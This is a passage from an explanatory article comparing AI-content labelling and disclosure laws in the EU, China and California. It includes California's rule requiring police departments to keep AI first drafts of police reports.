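| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026; the extra time for older systems ended on 2 December | Text, images, audio, video | No, though they may be evidence of a breach |
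| China's labelling measures | In force since 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Platforms must act on them; users may delete them |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Applies to AI companies since 2 August 2026; to large platforms from January 2027 and cameras from 2028 | Images, audio, video | No |
| California's law on AI-written police reports | In force since 1 January 2026 | Police reports | Yes, in the first draft |

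#### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. This requirement doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change what the user supplied. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave products already on the market until 2 December to comply. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the requirement, chiefly by combining signed metadata with watermarks, because neither is reliable alone.

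These are all deliberate marks. Article 50 does not require anyone to keep a stray citation code such as turn0search3, and a company that fixes the fault behind it breaks no rule.

The Act also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. If the council were in an EU country, it could therefore publish the library report without disclosure, provided somebody had reviewed it properly.

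An accidental trace could matter a great deal here. If a council claimed to have reviewed a report, "Would you like me to shorten this section?" on page twelve would cast doubt on that claim. The exemption for reviewed text rewards checking, which is more useful to readers than a label. But because of it, a missing disclosure can mean either that no AI wrote the text or that AI wrote it and a person approved it.

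#### China

China's measures require both visible and hidden labels. Visible labels, such as a line of text at the start or end of an article, inform readers. Hidden labels in the file's metadata identify the company that provided the service and give the content a reference number. The measures also encourage watermarks.

Online platforms must check uploads for these labels. If the metadata identify the content as AI-made, the platform must tell readers. If the metadata contain no such record but the user says AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither a record nor a user declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or "other traces" of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI output.

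This is the only one of the four laws that uses accidental traces in published work. A platform could rely on a leftover remark or a citation code with little risk. Relying on stock phrases would be much riskier, because most of the "suspected" labels would then be on human writing unless AI-made posts were common. The measures don't set an accuracy standard, so the fairness of the "suspected" label depends on which detector the platform chooses.

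The measures also forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or providing tools for doing so. The ban covers the visible and hidden labels that the measures define, so somebody who strips the metadata from a picture to pass it off as a photograph would break it, but an officer who deletes "turn0search3" would not. A humaniser that rewrites sentences without removing a label also seems to fall outside the ban.

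Users can ask for content without the visible label. The company may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep records about that user for at least six months. This makes the unlabelled copy easier to trace to a person than the labelled one, a considerable loss of privacy in a country where the government can punish people for what they publish.

#### California's AI Transparency Act

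California's act covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, audio and video the systems generate, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. The hidden disclosure must identify the company, the system and the time of creation. The act does not cover text, so it would apply to the AI picture on the library report's cover but not to the paragraphs inside, which contain the unchecked figures.

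Its most useful part takes effect in January 2027, when large platforms must let users see the provenance information in a file and may not knowingly strip it out where keeping it is technically feasible. That addresses the failure in *The Washington Post*'s test of Sora's credentials. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let buyers record provenance in what they capture.

It is too early to judge how well the European and Californian duties work, because the first deadlines passed only months ago. Earlier evidence suggests that checking compliance will matter more than how the rules are worded. The platforms Indicator tested had promised to label AI content but usually didn't.

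### Police reports and the first draft

California treats police reports differently, because a report can decide whether somebody goes to prison. Several companies sell programs that write these reports. The best known is Draft One, from Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras. It drafts a report from the audio on an officer's body camera, and the officer edits and signs it.

Under the state's law, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must carry a statement that identifies the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The police department must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program used.

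A requirement to keep the AI's first draft goes further than any disclosure rule for journals. From a declaration on the report, a defence lawyer learns only that AI was involved. With the first draft, the lawyer can compare the two versions and see whether the program or the officer wrote "he reached for his waistband". If the officer's testimony later conflicts with the report, the draft shows whether the mistake began with the software. The draft also preserves any accidental traces that the officer removed from the final report.

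The law addresses a complaint the Electronic Frontier Foundation made in 2025. The foundation reported that Draft One didn't save its drafts, and that an Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. The foundation objected that nobody could then separate the officer's words from the program's. An officer caught in a false statement could blame the AI, and nobody could disprove it. Departments and outside researchers also couldn't measure how often the program got things wrong, because only the corrected versions remained.

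A saved AI draft of a police report shows what the program suggested to the officer, which the camera recording can't. People tend to accept a fluent draft, and an officer who reads one before writing down their own memory may no longer be able to tell the two apart. Defenders of discarding drafts can make the reasonable points that the officer's signature makes them responsible for every word, and that a lawyer can check the report's accuracy against the recording. They can also point out that police never kept the half-finished versions officers typed. But those came from the same witness as the final report, while an AI draft comes from a company's software, which the defence can't cross-examine.

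Keeping drafts also has a drawback, because they may contain the names of victims and bystanders, or a program's mistaken accusation against someone the officer later removed from the report. The department already holds the recording, which usually includes the same people, so the added exposure is modest as long as the same limits on access cover both. The law requires the department to keep only the first draft, so if an officer deletes a passage and then asks for a second version, the final text could include wording that appears in neither the first draft nor the officer's notes.
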